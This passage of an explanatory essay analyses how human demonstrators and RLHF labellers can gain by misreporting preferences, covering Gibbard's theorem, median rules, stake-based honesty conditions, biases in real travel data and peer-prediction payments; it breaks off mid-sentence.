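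The demonstrator controls only the first term. They maximise it by choosing the same trajectory they would choose if no machine were learning from them, so honesty is their best strategy whatever the other demonstrators do.

Tariq gains from exaggerating because his reward peaks at 0.6 instead of rising steadily along the scale. In the grid world, the opportunity arises because the machine always follows the best policy for the inferred reward, so a small shift in the averages can switch it to a different route.

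### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a general test for whether a rule for combining demonstrations, such as averaging, is strategyproof, and traces the test to Barberà and Peleg (1990). Given everyone else's demonstrations, each person has a menu of results they could bring about with their own. The rule is strategyproof if an honest demonstration always produces the person's favourite result on that menu. When Lena demonstrates 0.2, Tariq's menu under averaging runs from 0.1 to 0.6. Averaging fails the test because an honest demonstration from Tariq produces 0.4, even though his favourite, 0.6, is on the menu.

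The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that very few rules pass if people may have any preferences at all over three or more results. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers rules that involve no chance. These must either let one person dictate the result or limit it to two possibilities. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) covers rules that involve chance, and Fickinger and colleagues apply it to trajectories. A strategyproof rule must be equivalent to drawing at random, with odds set in advance, from rules of two kinds:

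- *Unilateral* rules, under which only one person's trajectory affects what the machine does.
- *Duple* rules, under which the machine always follows one of the same two trajectories.

Copying a randomly chosen resident is a lottery over unilateral rules, and a majority vote between two fixed routes is a duple rule. The case in which honesty was best under feature matching also fits the theorem, because when rewards are weighted sums of features, reproducing the average feature counts gives each person the same expected reward as copying a randomly chosen demonstrator would.

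*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that a rule based on rankings must be a lottery over dictators if it cannot be manipulated and never picks a result when an alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Such a lottery picks one person at random and gives them their favourite, which can be bad for everyone. Fickinger and colleagues describe two people and three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. Copying one of them at random gives each an average of 0.3, while the middle option gives each 0.4. Each person demonstrates only their favourite, so a learner cannot tell from the recordings that the middle option is a good compromise.

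The theorem assumes finite numbers of people, trajectories and results, which is realistic for digital recordings of fixed length. It also assumes that people care only about what the machine does, so it doesn't cover demonstrations that have direct consequences or affect pay. It shows that, under any other rule, someone's best demonstration sometimes depends on what the others do, but it doesn't show how often people would gain by lying or by how much.

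### Medians and single peaks

The theorem also assumes that people may have any preferences, and more rules become possible without that assumption. The taxi riders have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each has one ideal point on a scale and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. A learner can then use the median, the middle value when the demonstrations are sorted.

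| | Lena | Joan | Tariq | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Tariq exaggerates | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.4 |

With the other two at 0.2 and 0.4, Tariq can only produce a median between 0.2 and 0.4. If he demonstrates honestly, the median is 0.4, the best he can get. He could move it only by demonstrating something below 0.4, which would take the taxi further from his ideal. Joan already has what she wants, and Lena, on the other side of the median, could also only move it away from her ideal.

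Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which people report only their ideal point. He proved that every strategyproof and efficient rule that treats all participants alike is a median, possibly with some fixed extra votes, but fewer of them than people. An extra vote makes the median usable with two people. If the collector adds a vote at 0.5, Lena and Tariq get 0.5. If the collector adds it at 0 instead, they get 0.2. Neither of them can gain by exaggerating in either case, but the collector's choice still affects the result.

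Using the median can reduce accuracy even when everyone is honest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers crowd workers who estimate how likely people are to prefer one language model answer to another. The median doesn't give full weight to the most accurate worker, so in the worst case its average error stays above that worker's however long the process runs. A standard method that shifts weight towards accurate workers avoids this problem, but workers can sometimes gain by misreporting their estimates.

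Fickinger and colleagues reject the assumption that rewards have a single peak, because rewards for real tasks often have several. For example, when a van blocks the middle of the road, a driver may be happy to pass it on either side but not to drive into it. If one person demonstrates passing on the left, another demonstrates passing on the right, and a third would have stopped behind the van, the median position is the middle of the road, where the van is.

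The problem is harder with several features, and Moulin left the extension to two dimensions open. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers strategyproof rules for several scales when preferences are separable, meaning that a person's ideal on one scale doesn't depend on the settings of the others. But a machine may not be able to set its features separately. Suppose three people share a household robot and each wants it to spend all its time on a different task. Two of the three want no time spent on any given task, so the median for every task is zero, but the robot's shares of time must add up to one.

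### How much damage one labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same conflict when people compare trajectories instead of supplying them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these people are called *labellers*, and they often compare answers from a language model. A dishonest labeller chooses as if they had reward weights other than their own.

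One method they analyse fits weights to each labeller separately, adds up everyone's weights, and picks the policy with the highest total, making a cautious allowance for estimation error. Their proof that one labeller can ruin the result works as follows with eleven people and two options:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

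Ten people put a weight of 1 on feature 1. The eleventh puts a weight of 1 on feature 2, and nobody cares about feature 3. With honest labels, option A has a total of 9.9 and option B has 0.1, so the learner picks A. If the eleventh person instead answers as if they put a weight of 10 on feature 3 and nothing on the others, B appears to have a total of 9.95. The learner then picks B, the real total falls from 9.9 to 0.1, and the liar gets all of the remaining 0.1.

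When the data are comparisons, people can claim a large weight by answering very consistently, because the usual model treats inconsistent answers as a sign of a weak preference. However, the example gives the liar unusual power, because it allows a weight ten times anyone's true weight and includes a feature that nobody values. If the learner capped all weights at 1, the lie would fail. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller can be manipulated, so the weakness isn't specific to methods that add up rewards.

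### The price of a strategyproof rule

They then prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. Suppose each of ten people has a different favourite option, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The shared option is worth 9.9 in total, while each favourite is worth about 1.

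By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof rule is a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. If one person dictates the result, they pick their private favourite, for a total of about 1. A duple rule can pick the shared option only if it is one of the rule's two possible results. With many options, some are almost never in that pair, and the shared option may be one of them. In both cases, the group gets about a tenth of what it could have had.

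The published proof has a gap because it treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship. Choosing a person at random and then tossing a coin between that person's top two choices is also strategyproof. In the example, this rule picks the shared option half the time, which gives an average total of about 5.5.

A different example restores the bound. In it, each person has 99 private favourites, all slightly better for them than the shared option. A strategyproof unilateral rule that treats all options alike never makes a worse option more likely than a better one, so it picks the shared option at most 1% of the time, and the average total is about 1.1. A rule that favours particular options can do better in some cases, but it does worse when the shared option is not among those it favours.

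### A median of inferred weights

To get around the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. Find the reward weights that make each labeller's choices most probable.
2. Put a margin of error around each labeller's weights, which shrinks as the labeller compares more pairs.
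3. Work out every median that is possible within these margins, taking the median separately for each feature.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The restriction is that the average feature counts the machine can achieve must form a box, meaning that the machine can set each feature anywhere in its range regardless of the others. The best policy then pushes every feature with a positive median weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative one to its minimum. Only the sign of each median matters, so the labellers are in effect holding a separate two-way vote on each feature, and exaggerating the size of a weight does not change the result.

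Real features often don't meet this condition. The commuter cannot choose minutes and noise independently, because the available roads link them. This example shows what can then go wrong. A household robot has one hour to spend on either cleaning or cooking, and three people value the two tasks as follows.

| | Cleaning | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Joan | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Tariq | 0.9 | 0.7 |
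| Median | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The robot cooks because cooking has the higher median, but Lena would rather it cleaned. If she claims that cleaning is worth 1.0 to her, the median for cleaning rises to 0.9 and the robot cleans. Lena gains 0.1, while the total reward falls from 2.1 to 1.8.

Even with a box, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. Someone with a faint preference may happen to give answers that suggest the opposite one, and can reduce that risk by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the most a labeller can gain is proportional to

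κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of pairs each person compares, and κ measures how poorly those pairs test the features. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Comparing four times as many pairs halves the limit. The pairs have to be informative about every policy the machine might follow, since a liar could steer it towards any of them.

If everyone is honest, the shortfall in average reward is at most proportional to

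√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

with the second term also multiplied by a factor for how well the pairs cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average. It shrinks as people join. The second comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of people unless each of them compares many more pairs. Without the constants and the coverage factor, the two terms are equal when n = k³, which for 100 people means a million comparisons each. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may need far fewer comparisons in practice.

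The first term also depends on how preferences are spread, because its proof assumes that the median approaches the average as more people join. That is true when preferences are spread symmetrically but not when they are lopsided. If 80 of 100 people give a feature a weight of −1 and the other 20 give it +10, the average is +1.2 and the median is −1, and adding more people in the same proportions changes neither.

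### Responses from 2026

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the learner knows each person's reported weights, so it doesn't have to estimate preferences from noisy choices, and ask which rules are strategyproof. They also assume the machine faces many *queries*, each a choice between two responses. A separate majority vote on each query is then strategyproof. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out strategyproof votes between two options, and a person's total reward is a sum over queries, so nobody gains by voting against their preference on one query to influence another.

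This result does not contradict the 1/k bound, even though both papers assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. The proof of that bound gives every option its own feature, so the weights can express any preferences. Choices between two responses leave much less room for manipulation.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also reach a more favourable view of ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels without recording who gave them. If the training queries resemble those the model will receive, the trained model has the same average effect as picking a random labeller for each query and following that person's answer. This is strategyproof when labellers always choose the response they prefer, a result for comparisons that parallels the case in which honesty was best under feature matching. When labellers do not always choose the response they prefer, each can gain by answering more decisively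 than their real preferences warrant. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed to be manipulable instead estimate each person's weights and then optimise for the group.

Following a random labeller can still waste a lot of reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case, which occurs when a few people feel strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. They also measured the loss on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, dilemmas for self-driving cars, and answers from language models. In all four data sets the loss was limited, and it was smaller where people agreed more. But some of the 2,387 people who judged language models' answers would have been worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

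*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists strategic labellers among the unsolved problems of training on human feedback. It recommends looking for rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, and asking labellers for richer information than a choice between two answers.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

The impossibility results also apply to demonstrations, because a trajectory with no consequences of its own is a message to the learner, and Gibbard's theorem covers any finite set of messages. The 1/k bound therefore applies to IRL too, if people may have any preferences over what the machine does.

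It is much less clear that the median algorithm carries over to demonstrations. A collector could run IRL on each person's trajectories separately, take the median weight for each feature, and train the machine on those medians. If IRL recovered everyone's weights exactly and the machine could set each feature independently, exaggerating would not help a demonstrator, for the same reason as before. Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for a limited number of trajectories, and the existing proof relies on properties of comparisons that demonstrations lack.

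In RLHF the collector chooses the pairs, so a labeller can't affect how well the pairs test the features, but a demonstrator chooses the trajectory and can avoid situations that would reveal a preference. If Tariq never drives near a school, his recordings contain almost no information about how he weighs speed against safety there, and the margin of error around that weight stays wide. The guarantee for comparisons doesn't cover this kind of manipulation.

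IRL can also infer the wrong sign for a weight even when the demonstrator is honest, either because two features always change together or because its model of the demonstrator's behaviour is wrong. If the error shifts most demonstrators' inferred weights in the same direction, the median weight will be wrong too.

A strategyproof rule protects only against people who act alone. If three of five residents agree to demonstrate 1.0, the median is 1.0 whatever the other two do. One person with three accounts could do the same, so a collector who relies on a median has to check who made each recording.

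## Do real consequences keep demonstrators honest?

Tariq could exaggerate freely because he drove in a simulator, where a brisk demonstration had no direct consequences for him. Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from behaviour that matters to the person instead. If Tariq demonstrates in a real car, driving more briskly than he likes gives him an unpleasant trip. Fickinger and colleagues call a learning method *collegial* when people get enough of their reward through their own actions to keep them honest. Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover demonstrations with direct consequences.

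Fickinger and colleagues argue that pranksters wouldn't have corrupted the chatbot Tay if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. But people write differently at work than among friends, so consequences that deter pranks can also change what sincere people write.

### How large the stake must be

An honest demonstration is a trajectory the person would choose if nobody were learning from it. Let Δ be the smallest amount of reward that a false demonstration costs the person directly, and let G be the most they could gain by steering the machine. The personal stake β multiplies the direct cost, so lying gains at most G − βΔ. Honesty is therefore best, whatever the others do and whatever the learning rule, if

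β × Δ > G

Fickinger and colleagues state a simpler condition. They assume that the reward for each step is a whole number between 0 and M, and claim that β > M is enough. This is correct for a task with one step, where a false choice reduces the demonstration's reward by at least 1 and can raise the reward from the machine's action by at most M. Over T steps, however, the reward from the machine's trajectory can range from 0 to T × M, while a false demonstration may still reduce the demonstration's reward by only 1 in total, so the condition should be β > T × M.

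Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth 0 or 1, and β is 2. An honest demonstration earns 10, but under this rule the machine then does something worth 0 to the demonstrator. Wasting one step earns 9 and leads the machine to do something worth 10. The total is 2 × 10 + 0 = 20 for honesty and 2 × 9 + 10 = 28 for lying, so the demonstrator does better by lying even though β is greater than M. Honesty is better only when β is above 10.

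For rewards that are not whole numbers, Fickinger and colleagues divide M by the gap between the best and second-best rewards for a single step. Multiplying by T doesn't fix this formula, because differences at separate steps can almost cancel. A trajectory with steps worth 1 and 0 beats one with steps worth 0.5 and 0.49 by only 0.01, although the single-step gap is 0.5. If the machine might otherwise take a trajectory worth 0, β has to exceed 100, but T × M divided by the single-step gap is 4. The calculation has to use the smallest gap between whole trajectories.

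However large the consequences, demonstrators can still choose between equally good trajectories. Someone who likes two routes equally loses nothing by demonstrating whichever one influences the machine more in the direction they want.

In practice, β depends on how long people demonstrate and how long the machine then operates. If Tariq records 100 of his own drives and later takes 1,000 trips in the taxi, and each trip matters equally to him, β is 0.1. In the earlier of their two papers, Fickinger and colleagues show how a longer demonstration period encourages honesty. The machine lets each person choose an option n times, treats their most frequent choice as a vote, and then acts once. To change their vote, a person must pick something other than their favourite at least half the time. If the favourite is worth 0.6 and the next best option 0.5, the person loses at least 0.1 × n/2 and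 gains at most 0.6, so honesty is the better choice when there are more than 12 rounds. If the machine then acts 1,000 times instead of once, the same argument requires more than 12,000 rounds.

### Small exaggerations survive

Driving style is a continuous scale, so Tariq can tell a lie as small as he likes and Δ is zero. Suppose his loss is the square of the distance from his ideal of 0.6, both on his own drive and in the taxi. If Lena honestly demonstrates 0.2 and Tariq demonstrates d, the taxi adopts the average, and his total loss is

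β(d − 0.6)² + ((d + 0.2)/2 − 0.6)²

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

2β(d − 0.6) + (d + 0.2)/2 − 0.6 = 0

d = (1.2β + 0.5)/(2β + 0.5)

The table gives the results when only Tariq is strategic and when both residents are, with the same β.

| β | Tariq, if Lena is honest | Taxi | Lena and Tariq, if both are strategic | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 |
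| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 and 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.405 | 0.19 and 0.61 | 0.40 |

Tariq's exaggeration never disappears entirely, because a small departure from the truth adds very little to the loss on his own drive. Demonstrating 0.61 adds only 0.0001β to that loss, and it moves the taxi from 0.400 to 0.405, which cuts his loss there by about 0.002. This exaggeration is worthwhile unless β is above about 20. An exaggeration a tenth as large is worthwhile until β reaches about 200.

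When both residents are strategic and β is at least 0.5, their exaggerations cancel and the taxi drives as it would if both were honest, though the collector still misjudges each of them. The exaggerations cancel only if both residents have equal stakes. If Tariq has less at stake than Lena, he exaggerates more and the taxi drives more as he prefers.

A small stake limits exaggeration much more effectively in a large group. Among 1,000 residents whose average is 0.4, Tariq's best exaggeration is about 0.2/(1,000β), or 0.0002 at β = 1. With no stake, he would still demonstrate 1.0, because even a tiny influence benefits him and exaggerating has no downside.

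Fickinger and colleagues also tested the idea on a grid with one honest demonstrator and one strategic one. Once β exceeded 100, the strategic demonstrator did best by being honest, and the total reward from the machine's trajectory rose significantly. This threshold is not comparable with the values in the table, because their solver weighs β times the demonstration's reward against a squared distance between feature counts, which is only a proxy for the reward the machine would bring.

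### A vote with consequences

A modest stake can help even when it falls short of the threshold. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who each vote for one of three options. The option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each person values their favourite option at a, their second choice at b and their last at c, and these values add up to 1.

If the other two people agree, the third vote changes nothing. If they disagree and one of them chose this person's favourite, an honest vote makes the favourite win. This person is tempted to lie only when one of the others chose their second option and the other chose their last. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth (a + b + c)/3 = 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second option makes that option win, which is worth b. Without a stake, lying is therefore the better choice when b is more than 1/3.

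Every possible set of values is a point in a triangle. The points where two given options are both worth more than 1/3 form a smaller triangle with sides a third as long, and so a ninth of the area. There are three pairs of options, so a third of all possible voters could gain by lying.

Now suppose that people also experience the option they vote for, with weight β. An honest vote brings βa + 1/3 and a vote for the second option brings βb + b. Lying pays only when

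b − 1/3 > β(a − b)

For a voter with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, lying gains 0.067 and loses 0.1β, so this voter stays honest at β = 1. Voters who favour the first option and value the second above 1/3 form a triangle with corners at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (2/3, 1/3, 0). At β = 1, the boundary between lying and honesty runs from the first corner to (5/9, 4/9, 0), a third of the way from the second corner to the third, so voters in only a third of the triangle's area would still lie. The share of all voters who would lie therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/9. For any β, the share is 1/(3 + 6β), which is 1/63 at β = 10.

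In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues reported the difference between announcing a preference and demonstrating it as 1/9. By this calculation the difference is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and 1/9 is the share of voters for whom manipulation remains possible. Even those voters seldom have an opportunity. If the others are equally likely to choose any option, the split of votes that makes manipulation worthwhile comes up two times in nine, and the voter has to foresee it.

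### Learning more than people's favourites

A large stake discourages helpful teaching as well as lying, so honest demonstrations may still give the machine too little information. In the office-supplies game, a person with a very slight preference for staples made one of each item so that the robot wouldn't overestimate that preference. With a stake of β on the person's own items, making one of each is worth 1.00β + 50.0 to them and making two staples is worth 1.02β + 45.9. Above β = 205, the person makes two staples, and the robot's output is then worth 45.9 to them instead of 50.

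When several people share a machine, their favourites alone may not reveal a good compromise, and Fickinger and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can keep growing in proportion to the time the machine operates, even if everyone always picks their best option. Their remedy is to share control of the machine with the people it serves, in a way that gets them to rank all the options. With K options, it works as follows:

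1. In each round, the machine lets each person in turn pick an option.
2. If the person hasn't picked that option before, the machine carries it out. The option scores 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on.
3. After each round, there is a small chance that the machine stops and chooses an option completely at random.
4. If the machine completes K rounds, it chooses an option with a probability proportional to its points.

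People prefer good things sooner, so they pick their favourite in the first round, their second choice in the next, and so on. Changing the order wouldn't help them in the final draw either, because it would move points from an option they like to one they like less.

In the later paper, Fickinger and colleagues set the chance of stopping after each round at 1 − 1/2^(1/K), where K is the number of options, so the machine stops early half the time overall. The earlier version set it at 1/2^(1/K), so with ten options the machine would have stopped after the first round 93 per cent of the time and learned almost nothing.

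The best possible total reward is provably at most about √(K log K) times the mechanism's average total, where K is the number of options and a constant factor is left out. For 100 options, √(K log K) is about 21. If each person's values add up to 1, choosing at random among 100 options can give an average total 100 times smaller than the best option's.

This protects against very bad results but doesn't reliably find the best one. In the earlier example, one person values the three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The options score 4/3, 1 and 4/3 points, so the mechanism picks the middle option, the compromise, about 30 per cent of the time. The two people's combined value averages 0.66, compared with 0.60 for copying a random person and 0.80 for always choosing the compromise.

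The mechanism also needs a short list of options, because everyone has to try all of them. Treating every trajectory on even a small grid as an option would take far too many rounds.

### Records of ordinary travel

Everyday travel has real consequences, since a bad route makes the traveller late. Most travellers also have little reason to think about what a machine will learn from their trip. Ziebart and colleagues used records of such trips in their study of Pittsburgh taxis. In 53 per cent of the test trips, the route their model rated most likely matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 43 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route.

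Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to the world's road network. They trained on 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation, after removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. The table shows how often each method's best route matched the driver's entire route.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
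| Fastest route | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties, such as for U-turns | 42.8% |
| IRL | 49.6% |

The last figure is a relative gain of 15.9 per cent over the hand-tuned method. The gain was 24.1 per cent for mopeds and scooters, which Barnes and colleagues could study only in a smaller region.

These results show that IRL predicts routes well, but they are weaker evidence that it recovers what travellers want. The largest model had a separate reward for every road segment, and some of those rewards corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This improves the directions, but the reward compensates for the map's error and doesn't show that drivers like that segment. Barnes and colleagues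 acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

Another weakness of navigation data is that the app has already suggested a route. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that routes a platform selects need not reveal what the population prefers. A traveller who follows Google's suggested route without thinking provides evidence about Google's earlier routing rules. Part of the model's accuracy may therefore come from predicting the app's suggestions.

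Tran and colleagues reviewed IRL and related methods for travel records. They found good evidence that these methods can handle large networks and incomplete records, but limited evidence on how people respond to actual changes, such as a new toll, or on whether a learned reward carries over to another network. In one study they describe, Zhao and Liang (2023) trained a model on taxi trips in Shanghai and predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data. Predicting those routes well doesn't show that the learned reward would hold in another city or under another transport policy.

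Tran and colleagues also recommend encoding known closures and legal limits as constraints on the available actions, so that the learner doesn't interpret a road people can't use as one they dislike.

### Whose interests the stakes reflect

Taxi drivers have a real stake in every trip, but a metered fare can reward them for taking a longer route. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) compares taxi trips from two New York airports. Detours added an average of 5.6 per cent to the distance of metered trips from LaGuardia, without saving passengers time. On fixed-fare trips from JFK, detours added only 1.5 per cent.

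*Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard* matches taxi trips with Uber trips that had the same start, destination and time. On metered airport routes, taxi drivers went 8 per cent further than Uber drivers on average, and further still with passengers from out of town. The difference disappeared on airport trips with a flat fare. Uber drivers also took longer routes to and from airports during surge pricing, when the platform raises fares because demand exceeds supply.

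These drivers' routes honestly reflect what pays them, and the drivers aren't trying to mislead a learner. A larger β would only make the fare count for more. A machine trained on metered trips could infer that longer routes are better, as it did when a collector paid the commuter by the minute. Trips with fixed fares would be better training data for a machine meant to serve passengers.

A machine that will advise drivers should learn the driver's own interest. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, used a year of GPS data from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou to learn where empty taxis should look for passengers. They grouped drivers into three ranks by skill and took ten taxis from each. The highest-valued areas included bus stations and hospitals, where one would expect many passengers.

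Other employees follow their employer's rules, so their trajectories reflect a mix of those rules and their own preferences. They may also have a lot to lose from what the machine does later. If it could replace them, β is small even though the work itself matters to them, and they again have the incentive behind the ratchet effect.

Having a livelihood at stake doesn't prevent people from manipulating an algorithm when the false signal costs them little money. ABC7 News reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together about five minutes before planes landed. The pricing algorithms responded as if there were a shortage of drivers and raised fares by $10 to $19, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. A driver who normally earns $30 an hour gives up at most $2.50 in five minutes. Warwick Business School's *Uber drivers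 found to be fighting back against their algorithmic management* describes research that found similar mass switch-offs among Uber drivers. These algorithms set prices and don't infer rewards, but in both cases the incentive to be honest depends on how much a person would lose by telling the particular lie, which can be small even when the job is important. The drivers also had to act together, since one driver going offline would hardly affect the price.

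### Habit, observation and harm

Real consequences don't make people aware of better options. In February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of two days. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow regular commuters before, during and after the strike. Some of those who had to find a new route kept using it after all the stations reopened, which suggests that their old route had not been their best. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more.

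These commuters made the journey every working day, so they had good reason to find the best route. An IRL model trained on their trips before the strike would have treated a lack of information as a preference for the worse route. Disruptions can help data collectors spot such errors by showing what people choose after trying an alternative.

Observation can change behaviour even when the stakes are already high. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a US car insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let it monitor them temporarily. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and the volunteers drove about 30 per cent more safely while monitored. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that customers would pay an average of $93 to avoid monitoring. The researchers think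 this may reflect concern for privacy or the extra effort of driving carefully.

Drivers risked a crash before, during and after the monitoring, so that risk alone didn't produce the careful driving. The discount gave them another reason to take care. A collector may prefer the monitored trips for teaching a car to drive safely. But using them to estimate how people trade safety against time would overstate people's caution, because the volunteers were safer drivers to begin with and drove even more carefully while the insurer was watching.

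Raising the stakes also exposes people to harm. If a trainee learns to operate a forklift in a working warehouse, the recording reflects real consequences, but a mistake can injure the trainee or someone nearby. Some of the most useful recordings would show how to recover from dangerous situations, such as a skid on ice, but nobody should have to create these on a public road. A simulator makes them safe to record but brings β close to zero, so the collector has to give people another reason to take care.

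## Can payments secure accurate trajectories when nobody knows the right answer?

In a simulator, pay has to give people a reason to take care. The collector can pay for good work if a reviewer can recognise it. When nobody can, the collector can compare what different people report, and economists have designed payments that use such comparisons to make honesty the best choice. Most of these payments are meant for short answers to simple questions, such as whether a robot put the cup on the shelf.

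### Spot checks

Suppose a collector pays w for each accepted clip, meaning a short recorded demonstration, and careful recording costs the demonstrator c in effort. Reviewers reject a careless clip with probability q and mistakenly reject a careful one with probability r. Careful work then earns (1 − r)w − c on average, and careless work earns (1 − q)w. Care pays only if

(q − r) × w > c

If a clip pays $2 and care costs the worker $0.50, the probability that a careless clip is rejected (q) must exceed the probability that a careful one is rejected (r) by more than 0.25 to make care worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the careless clips they watch and 10 per cent of the careful ones, a difference of 0.7. The reviewer then has to watch more than 0.25/0.7, or about 36 per cent, of all clips.

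Doubling the pay would halve that share, but it is cheaper to make more pay depend on each check. Suppose the collector groups clips into batches of ten, watches one clip at random, and pays either $20 for the whole batch or nothing. Each careless clip then costs the demonstrator 0.1 × 0.7 × $20 = $1.40 on average and saves only $0.50 of effort, so watching 10 per cent of clips is enough. But a careful demonstrator loses the whole $20 on one batch in ten.

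Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) studied crowds who label images or grade each other's coursework. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, they say random checks are very wasteful at the scale needed to create the right incentives. They don't show the calculation behind this claim, and the batch example suggests that the waste varies with how much pay depends on each check. They also credit an executive at Udacity, an online education company, with the warning that students may grade carefully until they pass an entrance test and then stop trying. Checks therefore have to continue throughout data collection.

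Spot checks can also push people towards a conventional style. Suppose reviewers reject half of careless clips, 5 per cent of careful clips in the usual style, and 30 per cent of careful clips in an unusual style, which they mistake for careless ones. Someone whose natural style is unusual then earns 0.7 × $2 − $0.50 = $0.90 for honest, careful work, $1.00 for careless work, and $1.40 for carefully imitating the usual style.

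### Why paying for agreement fails

When no reviewer can judge a clip reliably, the obvious substitute is a second opinion. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) showed that simply rewarding raters for agreeing can make honest people lie. Its example uses product ratings but works equally well with clips. In the clip version, half of the clips are good. Raters call a good clip "good" 85 per cent of the time and a poor clip "good" 45 per cent of the time, so they call 65 per cent of all clips "good".

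A rater who thinks a clip is poor can use these figures to predict what another rater will say. The probability that the other rater calls the clip "good" is

(0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.35 ≈ 0.54

A rater who earns money for agreeing should therefore say "good".

Miller and colleagues proposed *peer prediction*, which pays a rater according to how well their report predicts a second rater's report. The collector converts the first rater's report into probabilities for each report the second rater might give. The first rater's score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the second rater's actual report.

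| First rater's report | Forecast that the second says "good" | Score if the second says "good" | Score if the second says "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Poor" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A rater who thinks the clip is poor now expects a payment of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for calling it "good". The logarithm is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people get their highest average score from the forecast they believe. The collector makes the forecast for the raters, so they don't have to calculate anything. Adding a constant makes every payment positive without changing which report is best.

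Honesty is a *Nash equilibrium* under this scheme, meaning each rater does best by being honest if the others are honest too. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number also makes effort worthwhile, or outweighs a rater's outside interest in a particular answer.

The pay needed per unit of score can be large when judgements are noisy. In the example, watching the clip raises the expected score by only 0.024 over calling it "good" without watching. To make $0.10 of effort worthwhile, the collector has to pay more than $4.14 per unit of score, and payments then vary by about $3.74 depending on the second rater's answer. Miller and colleagues suggest comparing each rater with several others and averaging the scores, which removes some of the luck.

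The collector also has to know the percentages. They can be estimated from past ratings, but raters with different tastes need different percentages. Honesty can also fail when raters know something relevant that the form doesn't cover. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the scheme collects only the economist's own view, the economist may report a view closer to theirs.

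### Asking people to predict each other

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the collector to know these percentages. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the scheme on survey questions about private matters such as opinions and tastes. Weaver and Prelec give the score for an answer as

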